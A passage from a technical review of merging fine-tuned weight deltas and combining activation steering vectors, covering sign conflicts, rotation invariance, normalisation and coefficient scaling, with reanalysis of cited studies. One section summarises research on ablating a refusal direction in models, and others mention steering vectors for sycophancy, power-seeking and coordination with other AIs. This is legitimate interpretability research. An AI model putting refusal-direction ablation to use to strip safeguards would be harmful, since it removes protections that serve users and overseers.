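Nearly all the sign conflicts in the sum therefore disappeared, yet general accuracy still fell by 9.5 points. If the conflicts had caused the damage, removing most of them should have helped. The rescaling also adds noise, four times as much at a coefficient of 1 as at 0.25, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of sign conflicts. But the result fits the simpler explanation that the harm came from the whole sum's effect on the layers' outputs.

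TIES also fell short in autonomous driving. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, merged adapters they had trained for a driving planner in four regions and tested the result in new regions. A uniform average did worse than the best single adapter, and TIES didn't close the gap.

### What a count of sign conflicts measures

Two unrelated deltas conflict in sign on about half of their parameters, so a count of conflicts means little unless it is compared with the count expected by chance.

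If the entries of two deltas follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, that comparison has an exact form. Let c be the cosine between the deltas. We can picture the two entries for one parameter as the projections of a random point in the plane onto two lines whose directions differ by the angle arccos(c). The projections have opposite signs when the point lies in one of two opposite wedges, each with that same angle. The wedges cover a fraction arccos(c)/π of the plane, so the share of entries that agree in sign is

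1 − arccos(c)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

In the decision-model study, the signs agreed for an average of 66.5% of the parameters that both specialists in a pair had changed. Khan and colleagues calculate that 65.0% agreement would be expected from the pairs' cosines alone, which averaged 0.45, so the sign agreement adds little evidence of cooperation.

The cosine was mostly an artefact, because each delta was a specialist's weights minus those of the same general model and so contained the random variation from that model's training. Suppose three training runs add independent random changes a, b and g of equal length to the starting weights, with g belonging to the general model. The dot product of a − g and b − g is then about ‖g‖², and each difference has squared length 2‖g‖², so their cosine is 1/2. For that cosine, the formula gives a sign agreement of 2/3, although the differences have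 only the subtracted model in common. Khan and colleagues checked this with two additional general models trained from different random seeds, and found a cosine of 0.50.

Among the entries in the largest fifth of both deltas, 88.4% agreed in sign. That isn't strong evidence of cooperation either, because large entries rarely disagree in sign when the cosine is positive. For Gaussian entries with a cosine of 0.45, numerical integration gives agreement of about 96%.

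These counts may mostly reflect noise. Khan and colleagues compared specialists trained from different seeds and estimate that only about 3% of a specialist delta's squared length comes from its particular training recipe. The skill depends on that part, but the rest of the delta largely determines the sign count.

McClendon found the opposite case, two almost perpendicular deltas. He used reinforcement learning to train two LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. He trained one adapter on the easiest tasks and the other on tasks of medium difficulty. The deltas had a cosine between 0.06 and 0.10, and their signs agreed on 51.9% of the parameters that both had changed. He describes this agreement as chance, and the formula gives 51.9% for a cosine of 0.06.

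Because the signs agree on only about half of the shared parameters, TIES has to resolve conflicts on the other half, which it does by keeping the larger entry. The TIES merge completed 14.3% of 168 test tasks, compared with 15.5% for another merging rule, RAM+, and 16.1% for a model trained on both sets of tasks together. None of these differences was statistically significant. On a finer score, based on the share of checks passed within each task, both merges did worse than joint training but still couldn't be distinguished from each other.

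McClendon concludes that sign-based merging is nearly the same as plain averaging here, but he didn't test a plain average. The study also covers only one pair of adapters, with one training run each.

In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a mathematics model on worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning. The two deltas had opposite signs for 44.91% of the parameters. Unrelated deltas would conflict on about 50%, so these two are, if anything, slightly aligned, although the paper describes the conflict as severe interference. For Gaussian entries, 44.91% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.16. Even this slight alignment may not be real, because parameters that one of the copies left unchanged cannot conflict and would also lower the count.

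Yuan and colleagues then kept only the largest tenth of the entries in the reinforcement-learning delta. Of these, 48.33% had the opposite sign to the matching entry in the other delta when that delta was complete, and 7.1% did when it was cut to its largest tenth as well. They infer that many conflicts come from small entries. But the drop doesn't show that small entries conflict more than large ones, because an entry set to zero can't conflict with anything. Removing 90% of the other delta at random would have lowered the share further, to about 4.8%.

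The difference in size between the two deltas is a more serious problem for TIES. The delta from worked solutions was about 30 times as long as the other. Because TIES chooses each parameter's sign by total size, the larger delta determines the sign in nearly every conflict, regardless of what the smaller one contributes to the merged model's reasoning.

### A conflict that depends on the coordinates

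Whether two weight deltas have a sign conflict depends on the choice of coordinates. Consider a layer with two inputs whose typical input is C = (1, 1)/√2 on one task and D = (1, −1)/√2 on another. Let the first delta be 2u(1, 1)/√2 and the second u(−1, 1)/√2, where u is an output direction. Their weights on the first input have opposite signs. But the first delta adds 2u on C and nothing on D, while the second adds −u on D and nothing on C, so they are compatible by the standard of weight disentanglement.

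Their entries, as multiples of u, are:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| First delta | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Second delta | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Plain sum | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Sign election without trimming | 1.41 | 1.06 |

The deltas conflict on the first input, where sign election keeps 1.41 and discards −0.71. On the second input they agree, so it averages 1.41 and 0.71. The effect on the two tasks is:

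| | Change on C | Change on D |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | +2u | −u |
| Plain sum | +2u | −u |
| Sign election without trimming | +1.75u | +0.25u |

The plain sum produces both intended changes exactly. Sign election slightly weakens the first and reverses the second. No choice of λ corrects the reversal, because a positive coefficient cannot change the sign of +0.25u.

We can also describe each input by how far it lies along C and along D. This rotates the coordinates, so C becomes (1, 0) and D becomes (0, 1), and the same two deltas become 2u(1, 0) and u(0, −1). They share no nonzero entry, so their signs don't conflict and sign election returns their exact sum. The layer computes the same outputs in both coordinate systems, but sign election does damage only in the original one.

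In a transformer, one can rotate some coordinates freely but not others. Each neuron in a feed-forward network passes through a nonlinear function separately, so its sign and size are meaningful, and rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. The up-projection and the query, key and value matrices read the residual stream. In many architectures, one can rotate their inputs without changing the model's outputs, as long as one rotates everything else that touches the stream to match. The example with C and D can therefore occur in these matrices. The down-projection takes neurons as inputs and writes to the stream, so one can rotate its outputs but not its inputs, and the signs of its entries depend partly on the choice of stream coordinates.

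### Multipliers as a middle case

Yadav and colleagues also tested TIES on (IA)³, a form of fine-tuning that lies between a full weight delta and a steering vector. (IA)³ leaves the original weights alone and learns one multiplier for each coordinate of the keys, the values and the neurons. If z is one of these activation vectors, the adapted model uses

(1 + ε) ⊙ z = z + ε ⊙ z

where 1 is a vector of ones and ε is the learned change. Like a steering vector, ε has one entry for each activation coordinate. But what it adds, ε ⊙ z, is a product with the input, equivalent to a weight delta with ε on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With ε = (0.5, 0.5), the activation (2, 0) changes by (1, 0) and the activation (0, 2) by (0, 1). A steering vector (0.5, 0.5) would change both by the same amount.

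A sign conflict between two sets of multipliers means that one task needs a neuron to be stronger and the other needs it to be weaker. If the first needs it 40% stronger and the second 30% weaker, the entries are 0.4 and −0.3. A plain sum makes the neuron 10% stronger, which suits neither task, while sign election makes it 40% stronger, which suits the first. Because both tasks act on the same neuron, the conflict remains even if the coordinates are rotated.

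Even so, the two multipliers interfere only when the neuron is active. If it is active on the first task and inactive on the second, the entry −0.3 has no effect on the second task, and the right fix is to drop it. TIES might drop it, but only because it is the smaller entry. The tests on (IA)³ therefore support TIES in a case where each entry controls a meaningful unit and its effect depends on the input. The entries of a steering vector in the residual stream are not designed to have either property.

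### Does the residual stream have preferred coordinates?

The rotation argument applies to the whole stream. For any rotation R, we can replace each matrix W that writes to the stream with RW, and each matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. The stream then carries Rh instead of h, but every reading matrix gives the same output as before, because WRᵀRh = Wh. Normalisation that divides the stream by its length doesn't interfere, since a rotation preserves length. Its learned scale factors, one for each coordinate, can move into the matrices that follow it. The new model therefore produces the same text as the old one.

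In the rotated model, the steering vector v becomes Rv. Cosines between steering vectors stay the same, and so does the effect of adding them, since Rv₁ + Rv₂ = R(v₁ + v₂), but the signs of their entries can all change. So two models that behave identically, with steering vectors that have identical effects, could have quite different numbers of sign conflicts.

Gemma 2 is an exception to this argument. As noted above, it normalises the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts just before adding them to the stream. The scale factors in this normalisation act on individual stream coordinates, and no matrix follows that could absorb them, so the architecture of such a model distinguishes some coordinates from others.

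Training can also give coordinates a special role that the architecture doesn't require. Many trained transformers have a few outlier coordinates, whose values are far larger than the rest on almost every token. A random rotation would spread those values over the whole stream. One common explanation for the outliers is that optimisers such as Adam scale each parameter's updates separately, which makes training depend on the choice of coordinates.

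Outliers are a reason to be careful when trimming a steering vector by size. Suppose an ordinary coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and an outlier has a standard deviation of 50. A difference of means over two groups of 200 unrelated prompts then has a standard error of 0.1 in the ordinary coordinate and 5 in the outlier. The outlier's entry may be the largest in the steering vector by chance, and trimming by size would keep it while removing smaller entries that reflect the behaviour.

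Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, present more direct evidence for preferred coordinates. They studied a refusal direction in four models, removing the part of the activation that lies along it instead of adding a fixed vector. They kept only the direction's largest coordinates, enough to cover 95% of its squared length. This took 51% to 54% of the coordinates and preserved most of the effect. They interpret this as a sign that the direction is partly aligned with the coordinate axes.

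The refusal directions are only slightly more concentrated than a random direction. In a vector with random Gaussian entries, the largest 55% of its entries by magnitude hold 95% of the squared length.

Siu and colleagues also ran a control that rotated the refusal direction at random and used its largest coordinates, and the effect almost disappeared. But they left the activations unrotated, so the rotated direction was a random direction in the original stream and should fail with or without the restriction to large coordinates. A more informative control would write the original direction in rotated coordinates, remove its small entries, and rotate the result back. If the entries were Gaussian, keeping the largest half would preserve about 93% of the squared length, so the resulting direction would probably work about as well as the one restricted in the original coordinates.

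They also found that the separate attention and feed-forward parts that build up the refusal direction had their largest outputs in different coordinates from one another, and that these didn't match the direction's own largest coordinates. This fits poorly with the idea that particular coordinates are reserved for refusal.

### Electing signs among steering vectors

For steering vectors, the arcsine formula implies that a sign count is mostly a rough measure of the cosine, c. The table shows the formula's values for two steering vectors of length 1 with Gaussian-like entries, and how far their sum moves the activation along each vector, which is 1 + c.

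| Cosine c | Entries with the same sign | Movement along each vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 65% | 1.45 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| −0.45 | 35% | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0% | 0 |

When two steering vectors have a cosine of zero, half of their entries have opposite signs, but adding both vectors still moves the activation by each one's full length along its own direction. Reinforcement in the matching entries exactly offsets cancellation in the conflicting ones. At a cosine of −0.45, the shift along each vector's direction is shorter by 0.45 times the other vector's length.

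Sign election would make the perpendicular case worse. Let a and b be the entries of the two vectors at one coordinate, scaled to have variance 1. Where the signs agree, sign election gives (a + b)/2, and the product of this with a + b is 1 + 2/π on average. Where they conflict, it gives the larger entry, and the product with a + b is 1 on average. Each case covers half of the coordinates, so the overall average is

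½(1 + 2/π) + ½ = 1 + 1/π ≈ 1.32

By symmetry, half of this belongs to each vector, so the combined vector moves the activation by 0.66 along each original vector instead of 1.

A larger coefficient can restore the movement lost along the two vectors, but it can't remove the movement that sign election adds in other directions. A weighted sum of two vectors stays in the plane they span. Sign election treats each coordinate separately, so its result leaves that plane, and about 29% of the result's squared length lies outside it. When the result is rescaled to move by 1 along each vector, it also moves by about 0.9 outside the plane. The directions of this extra movement depend on the choice of coordinates, and the contrasting examples used to compute the two vectors give no reason to steer along them.

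When two steering vectors point in exactly opposite directions, sign election keeps the larger one and discards the other. Given +u and −0.9u, it finds a conflict at every coordinate and returns +u, which is the same as leaving the second vector out. When different inputs need different changes, the gates discussed above are more suitable.

The coordinates may still carry information that the cosine misses, for example if later layers respond strongly to a few outliers. One could test this by electing signs both in the original coordinates and in randomly rotated ones, then rotating the second result back. Both results should move equally far along the original vectors, so that neither is simply stronger. The original coordinates matter if sign election improves the steered model only there, and the signs themselves are irrelevant if it does equally well in both.

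The meaning of a sign conflict also depends on where the user adds the vectors. Before the neurons' nonlinear function, each entry pushes one neuron towards or away from being active, so a conflict has the same clear meaning as in (IA)³. After that function, the down-projection W_d turns an added vector v into the fixed vector W_d v in the residual stream, so the sum of two such vectors behaves like any other sum of vectors there.

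The decision-model study's lesson about false alignment applies to steering almost unchanged. Suppose a user builds vectors for politeness and brevity by subtracting the mean activation of the same neutral prompts from the mean activation for each behaviour. Any random error in the neutral mean enters both vectors with the same sign. If the vectors consisted only of random error, equally large in all three means, their cosine would be 0.5 and two thirds of their signs would agree, even though the behaviours are unrelated. Using a separate group of neutral prompts for each vector avoids this.

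### Redundant entries in a steering vector

In a weight delta, an entry can be redundant because thousands of others contribute to the same output. A steering vector adds only one number to each coordinate at its site. Written as [0 v], the constant-coordinate form used above, it has one active input, so n is 1 in the formula for DARE's error. With p = 0.9, the relative error in each coordinate is √9, or 300%, compared with 7.5% for the layer with 1,600 inputs.

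Later layers do average over the coordinates when they read the stream. Suppose a later layer measures how far the activation lies along a direction r of length 1, and let κ be the cosine between r and the steering vector. If the entries of both are similar in size and the stream has d coordinates, DARE's relative error in this measurement is

√(p / ((1 − p)d)) / κ

With d = 1,600 and κ = 0.1, dropping 40% of the entries gives an error of about 20%, and dropping 90% gives an error of about 75%. Many more entries could be dropped for the same error if the reading direction closely matched the steering vector. Whether a steering vector is redundant in DARE's sense therefore depends on how the rest of the model reads it.

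*What Drives Representation Steering?* includes an experiment of this kind on refusal vectors. Dropping up to about 40% of the entries at random preserved most of the effect, as did dropping up to about 80% when the smallest entries went first. As described, these experiments only set entries to zero, whereas DARE also enlarges the rest. By comparison, the decision model's weight deltas lost almost nothing when DARE removed a random 90% of their entries and the coefficient was 0.25.

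Most of the gap between 40% and 80% follows from geometry, so it is weak evidence that the large entries carry the behaviour. Randomly dropping 40% of the entries leaves a vector with a cosine of √0.6, or 0.77, with the original. For Gaussian entries, the largest 20% hold about 65% of the squared length, so removing the smallest 80% leaves a vector with a cosine of about 0.81. In both cases the effect persisted until the vector had turned roughly the same angle from its original direction.

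The experimenters could remove even more entries, about 85% to 96% depending on the model, when they chose them by their estimated effect on the output. Steering vectors obtained in different ways also shared more of the important coordinates than chance would predict, which is some evidence that these coordinates matter to the later layers.

High sparsity alone is weaker evidence, because a vector can look sparse in any coordinates if the entries to keep are chosen by their effect. Suppose eight entries contribute 3, 2, 1, 1, −1, −1, −2 and −2 to the behaviour, for a total of 1. Keeping only the first entry gives three times that total, because it removes the other seven contributions, which sum to −2. The vector then looks sparse even though all eight entries contributed to its original effect.

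All of these figures are for refusal vectors applied one at a time. They show that a vector can be made shorter or sparser without losing its effect, but removing entries reduces interference with a second vector only if those entries were disturbing the second behaviour. The disturbance most likely to be removed this way is random error in the vector. With 128 prompts in each group, the number used for the refusal vectors, and a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,600 coordinates, the errors have a combined length of about 5. If the true difference between the groups has length 10, noise makes up a fifth of the steering vector's squared length. Trimming removes this noise efficiently only when the true difference is concentrated in a few coordinates. Using four times as many prompts halves the noise's length whether or not the difference is concentrated in this way.

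## Coefficients, vector length and normalisation

A weight delta has a natural unit, because adding τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ to the original weights with a coefficient of 1 restores the fine-tuned model exactly. Each task in a merge therefore has a fine-tuned model that shows the effect of its delta alone at full strength, and the CLIP experiments normalise accuracy against that model. The best coefficient for the merge is often smaller than 1, but the reference model stays the same.

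The unit is partly arbitrary because it depends on when training stopped. Training for twice as long gives a different delta, also with a coefficient of 1. But in both cases, a coefficient of 1 corresponds to a model that somebody trained and can test.

With a steering vector made from a difference of means, a coefficient of 1 moves the mean of the contrasting group onto the mean of the group that shows the behaviour, at the site where the vector is added. It doesn't reproduce a trained model. A new prompt belongs to neither group, and the later layers are not guaranteed to turn the shifted activation into the behaviour. When a vector is trained by gradient descent, training sets its length, so a coefficient of 1 reproduces the steered model that the training improved. Most steering vectors lack a natural unit because of how they are made, rather than because they act on activations.

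### Choosing a coefficient

Raw coefficients are hard to compare even within one experiment. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, used coefficients from 50 to 500 on a Qwen model and from 500 to 5,000 on a Gemma model, in both directions. The Qwen range was lower because that model's activation vectors were shorter at the chosen layer. The experimenters chose each coefficient on half of the questions, by how much its effect differed from that of random vectors, and tested mostly on the other half.

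One remedy is to express the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of the stream. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses the stream's length at the chosen layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's own activation:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

where v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. A coefficient of 0.5 then adds a vector half as long as the activation in any layer of any model. This is no longer quite a fixed offset, because its length follows h.

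Two steering vectors of equal length can still have different effects. In the earlier example of random error, with 128 prompts in each group, the true difference had length 10 and the error had length 5, which makes the steering vector about 11.2 long. With 16 prompts, the error is about 14.1 long and the vector about 17.3. Both vectors move the activation by 10 in the right direction, but the second adds nearly three times as much noise. If the user scales both to the same length, the movement in the true direction is 89% of that length for the first vector and 58% for the second.

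This may explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025). Vectors made from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while those made from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Steering improved as the number of examples grew, even though the raw differences between the groups became smaller.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual choice of coefficient as "largely heuristic". It proposes finding the largest coefficient that doesn't make the output degenerate, then searching only below it. This sets an upper limit for each vector but doesn't give the coefficient a unit.

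### Vectors that are unreliable alone

A steering vector can also fail on many inputs when used on its own. For *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun built a vector for each of 36 behaviours from 250 pairs of answers and added it to layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with a coefficient of 1. He tested each vector on 500 new questions with two possible answers. For each question, he took the logit (the model's score for a token before the softmax) of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer.

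About a third of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved this difference the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and at 50% steering is as likely to move the difference the wrong way as the right way. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions and worked examples. None was clearly better, and with each of them steering had the wrong effect on between 29% and 43% of the questions.

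Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer well:

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it.
- **Separability** is the distance between the two groups' means along the steering vector, divided by their typical standard deviation along it.

Behaviours that scored higher on either had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

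Directional agreement also affects a vector's length. Suppose there are many differences, all of length L, and the cosine between two of them averages c. The cross terms dominate the squared length of their mean, so

‖v‖ ≈ L√c

The average cosine between the differences and v is then √c too. If c is 0.64, the vector has a length of 0.8L, and if c is 0.09, it has a length of 0.3L. A coefficient of 1 therefore gives a weaker push when the examples disagree more. Raising the coefficient restores the length, but it also pushes further in the wrong direction on inputs where the vector backfires.

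Braun added the vectors at their raw lengths, so part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from differences in vector length. The share of questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect is better evidence, because when steering is weak, a vector's length doesn't change the direction of its effect.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the test to six models and 38 datasets. They measured steerability as the change in the logit difference per unit of coefficient. Their best predictor of it was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. They point out that these correlations don't establish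 a cause.

They also built artificial activations with a known feature direction, and found that the ratio tracked how closely the steering vector matched it, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Simple algebra predicts this. If S is the ratio for the true difference and each group has n examples, the squared cosine between the steering vector and the true direction is about

S / (S + 1/n)

provided that the other features average out to zero. For a fixed n, this rises with S.

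By contrast, *What Can We Actually Steer?* concludes that measures of separation predict success poorly. The two findings may be compatible, because the paper's conclusion rests partly on the raw size of the differences, which sampling error inflates. The signal-to-noise ratio instead compares their size with the spread.

### Telling a weak vector from interference

If two behaviours are both weak under combined steering, at least one vector may have been weak to begin with. Telling these cases apart takes four measurements: no edit, each vector alone, and both together, with the same coefficients throughout. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₁₂ be the scores for the first behaviour in these four conditions. The first vector's own effect is s₁ − s₀. What the second vector takes away is

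s₁ − s₁₂ = (s₀ − s₂) + (s₁ + s₂ − s₀ − s₁₂)

The first bracket measures how much the second vector alone harms the first behaviour. The second bracket measures the further loss that appears only when the vectors are combined.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports all four measurements for the case of a user who wants a model to be warmer but less sycophantic. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the answer showing the trait.

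| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |

Adding the sycophancy vector to the warmth vector lowers warmth by 36 points, from 66.0 to 30.0. The sycophancy vector alone lowers it by 35 points, so only one point comes from the combination, and the two vectors' effects on warmth add up almost exactly. The warmth vector was also weak, with an effect of 4.5 points. The first and last rows alone would have wrongly suggested that two good vectors had interfered with each other.

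Percentages can hide a loss from combining vectors, or make one appear where there is none, because they cannot go below 0 or above 100. Logit differences don't have these limits. Averages can also hide the fact that a vector helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half, so it is worth comparing the four conditions prompt by prompt.

### How normalisation makes vectors compete

Two vectors can weaken each other even when they are perpendicular. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all normalise the stream before each attention and feed-forward layer with RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. As *Angular Steering* (2025) notes, the division puts every activation on a sphere of fixed radius. Lengthening one vector in the stream therefore increases its share of that radius and reduces the share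 of everything else, including the other vector.

In a simplified example, an activation h has length 10, two steering vectors each have length 5, and all three are perpendicular to one another. Normalisation scales their total to length 1, with the learned factors ignored. The first vector's component after normalisation is 5/√(100 + 25) = 0.447 when it is added alone and 5/√(100 + 25 + 25) = 0.408 when the second is also added.

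| Length of each vector | First vector alone | First vector with the second | h with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.408 | 0.816 |
| 20 | 0.894 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The first vector loses 9% of its component at length 5 and 25% at length 20. These numbers come from an illustrative calculation, not from any of the works named here.

A larger coefficient can restore the components in the first row but not those in the second, because the squares of the components always add up to 1. Lengthening both vectors from 5 to 5.8 brings each one's component back to 0.447, although the component for h falls to 0.775. Two perpendicular vectors can never both have components of 0.894, because the squares would add up to 1.6. If the two vectors are equally long, neither component can exceed 0.707, whatever their length.

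Normalisation also limits what a single vector can do. A vector of length 200 would leave h with a component of only 0.05 after normalisation, so the next layer would receive almost the same input whatever the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* predicts that the output stops depending on the prompt when the coefficient is very large.

*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) supports this with experiments on video generators, whose layers use similar normalisation. Some tokens in these models have one coordinate far larger than the rest. Removing that coordinate strengthened the attention and feed-forward contributions to the stream, and amplifying it weakened them.

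Such outliers also make the length of h a poor reference for judging the size of a steering vector. If an activation has length 10 and one coordinate has magnitude 8, the remaining coordinates together have length 6. A steering vector of length 5 is then half as long as the full activation but nearly as long as the activation without the outlier.

### Lengths and angles of real steering vectors

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, compared the lengths of steering vectors for personality traits such as humour, empathy and deception in Llama 3.2 3B. At layer 7, the longest vector was up to 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was smaller at layers 14 (1.4) and 21 (1.6). The trait with the longest vector also changed from layer to layer. If two perpendicular vectors differ in length by a factor of 2.8, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer and 0.34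 with the shorter, so an unweighted sum mostly steers towards the trait with the longer vector.

For conversational tones at layer 14, the cosine between the concise and expert vectors was −0.45, and between the casual and empathetic vectors it was 0.46. In the example above with vectors of length 5, a cosine of −0.45 reduces each vector's normalised component from 0.408 to 0.244, and a cosine of 0.46 raises it to 0.555. At moderate lengths, the angle between two vectors therefore matters much more than normalisation. Scaling the vectors to equal length corrects the imbalance between traits but does not change the angles between them.

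### Rotation in place of addition

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, turns part of the activation instead of adding to it. For each trait it uses the steering vector and a second direction, which captures the largest remaining variation among the training differences. At each new token it works as follows:

1. Measure the activation's component along each steering vector. A trait with a positive component needs no correction. Otherwise, its gate is the size of the negative component.
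2. Add the steering vectors, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by its gate, to get a target direction.
3. Take the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the active traits' directions, and point it along the target without changing its length.
4. Leave the rest of the activation alone.

Suppose an activation has components of −3 and −4 along two perpendicular trait vectors, and zero along the second directions. The gates are then 3 and 4, and the target is (0.6, 0.8). The part of the activation along these directions changes from (−3, −4) to (3, 4) and keeps its length of 5.

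Because the activation keeps its length, steering does not reduce the share of its other contents. However, increasing one trait still reduces the other, since their squared components in the example must add up to 25.

Rotation alone had little effect on tokens with only a small component in the traits' space. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore include an optional boost, which adds a gated vector after the rotation, so the length is no longer fixed. Adjusting the boost for each combination of traits gave the best scores with one or two traits.

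They compared ORBIT with summed vectors on every combination of one, two or three traits out of five. The table shows GPT-4o mini's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how strongly the text expressed the requested traits.

| Model | Traits at once | Unsteered | Summed vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1.29 | 2.89 | 3.48 |
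| | 2 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| | 3 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| | 3 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT was ahead in every row. On the five conversational tones its lead was smaller, and summed vectors scored slightly higher with three tones in two of the models.

Better handling of interference explains only part of ORBIT's lead, because ORBIT was already ahead with one trait, when there was no other vector to interfere. In Llama 3.2 3B, its lead was 1.30 points with one trait, 1.53 with two and 1.42 with three, so most of the lead in that model seems to come from stronger steering for each trait. In the other two models, the lead at least doubled between one trait and three, which suggests less interference. ORBIT also differs from plain addition in acting at every layer and in its gates, so we can't tell from the table how much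 of the lead is due to rotation.

The experiment isn't a clean version of the four-condition test either. For each combination, Ghasemi and colleagues chose a new coefficient for the summed vectors, the largest that kept the text coherent. Two vectors together raised Qwen's score only from 1.66 to 1.69, which may be due to cancellation or to a small coefficient. The unsteered scores also rise with the number of traits, even though every trait appears equally often for each number of traits, so something in the rating must have changed as well.

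*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that adding a vector and then restoring the activation's original length can be exactly the same as a rotation method called Spherical Steering. The next RMSNorm removes any difference in length, so the layer it feeds receives the same input whether or not the length was restored. The length still matters after that, because later layers add their outputs to the stream, and those outputs make up a smaller share of it when the activation is longer.

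### Clipping, setting and orthogonalising

Ogasawara and colleagues (October 2026) try to give steering vectors a unit based on behaviour. For each vector, they plot the behaviour's score on training questions against the coefficient. They find the interval around zero over which the score climbs from near its lowest value to near its highest, and relabel its ends −1 and +1, a step they call clipping. For a power-seeking vector, the score levelled off below about −0.6 and peaked near 0.5, so the new +1 is the old 0.5. The unit depends on the questions used to score the behaviour, and it describes each vector only when that vector is applied alone.

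They also replace addition with a rule that sets the activation's position along the vector. If u is the vector scaled to length 1 and t is the target position,

h ← h + (t − u·h)u

"Parametrised" steering leaves an activation unchanged if its component along u is already t, and moves it further the further that component is from t. Expanding the formula gives h − u(u·h) + tu. The middle term is a rank-one weight delta that removes the old component, and the last term is an ordinary steering vector, so the method combines the two kinds of edit.

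When two vectors overlap, setting the position along the second changes the position along the first. Ogasawara and colleagues solve this by writing the part of h in the vectors' plane as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and setting z₁ and z₂ directly, so the order no longer matters. They tested the approach on Llama 2 7B Chat with pairs of traits. One pair was power-seeking and coordination with other AIs, whose vectors had a cosine of 0.87. In the table, sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score when the other trait's strength changed. Range is how far the first trait's score could move between −1 and +1 while the other stayed at +1. Both are averages over pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87.

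| Method | Sensitivity | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Adding clipped vectors | 1.51 | 1.79 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 0.98 | 3.04 |
| Setting z₁ and z₂ | 0.83 | 3.51 |

When they set the measured trait second, its sensitivity was only 0.36, but the other trait is then disturbed instead. They acknowledge that some interference remains with their full method. One possible reason is geometric. After the edit, the activation's position along u₁ is z₁ + c·z₂, where c is the cosine between the vectors. With c = 0.87, setting z₁ to 1 and z₂ to −1 leaves the activation at only 0.13 along u₁. For a later layer that reads along u₁, most of the first edit would still be cancelled.

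The new coordinates also shouldn't affect plain addition, because adding α to z₁ and converting back adds exactly αu₁, as before. Ogasawara and colleagues nevertheless report that orthogonalising raised warmth under additive steering from 30.0% to 42.0%. If the method works as they describe, this gain must come from something else in the procedure, such as a different effective coefficient.

A further test suggests that scaling matters more than overlap. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias, and counted how often it preferred the desired answer:

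| Method | Truthfulness (%) | Toxicity (%) | Bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.0 | 89.0 | 59.5 |
| Adding vectors, unclipped | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| Adding vectors, clipped | 54.0 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| Setting positions | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Setting positions, orthogonalised | 78.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |

Clipping alone recovered about half of the loss on truthfulness and most of it on the other two measures. Orthogonalising slightly lowered all three scores. Similarly, the plain merge in the decision-model study failed with a coefficient of 1 but worked with 0.5, so wrong scaling can explain failures in both merging and combined steering.

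### Weight deltas under the same limits

Normalisation affects merging and steering in the same way. A weight delta ΔW in the down-projection adds ΔWh to the residual stream, and the next layer normalises the total. Suppose two deltas add vectors of length 5, perpendicular to each other and to an activation of length 10. If the total is scaled to unit length, adding the second vector reduces the first one's component from 0.447 to 0.408, as it would with steering vectors. Fine-tuning adjusted each delta with normalisation in place, but without the other delta's contribution.

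Weight deltas also damage the text when their coefficients are too large. Xu and colleagues compared changes to one down-projection matrix, LoRA adapters on the same matrix, and steering vectors, in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each prompt they took one answer that shows the target behaviour and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities p and q, the two measures are

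preference = log(p/q)

utility = log((p + q)/(1 − p − q))

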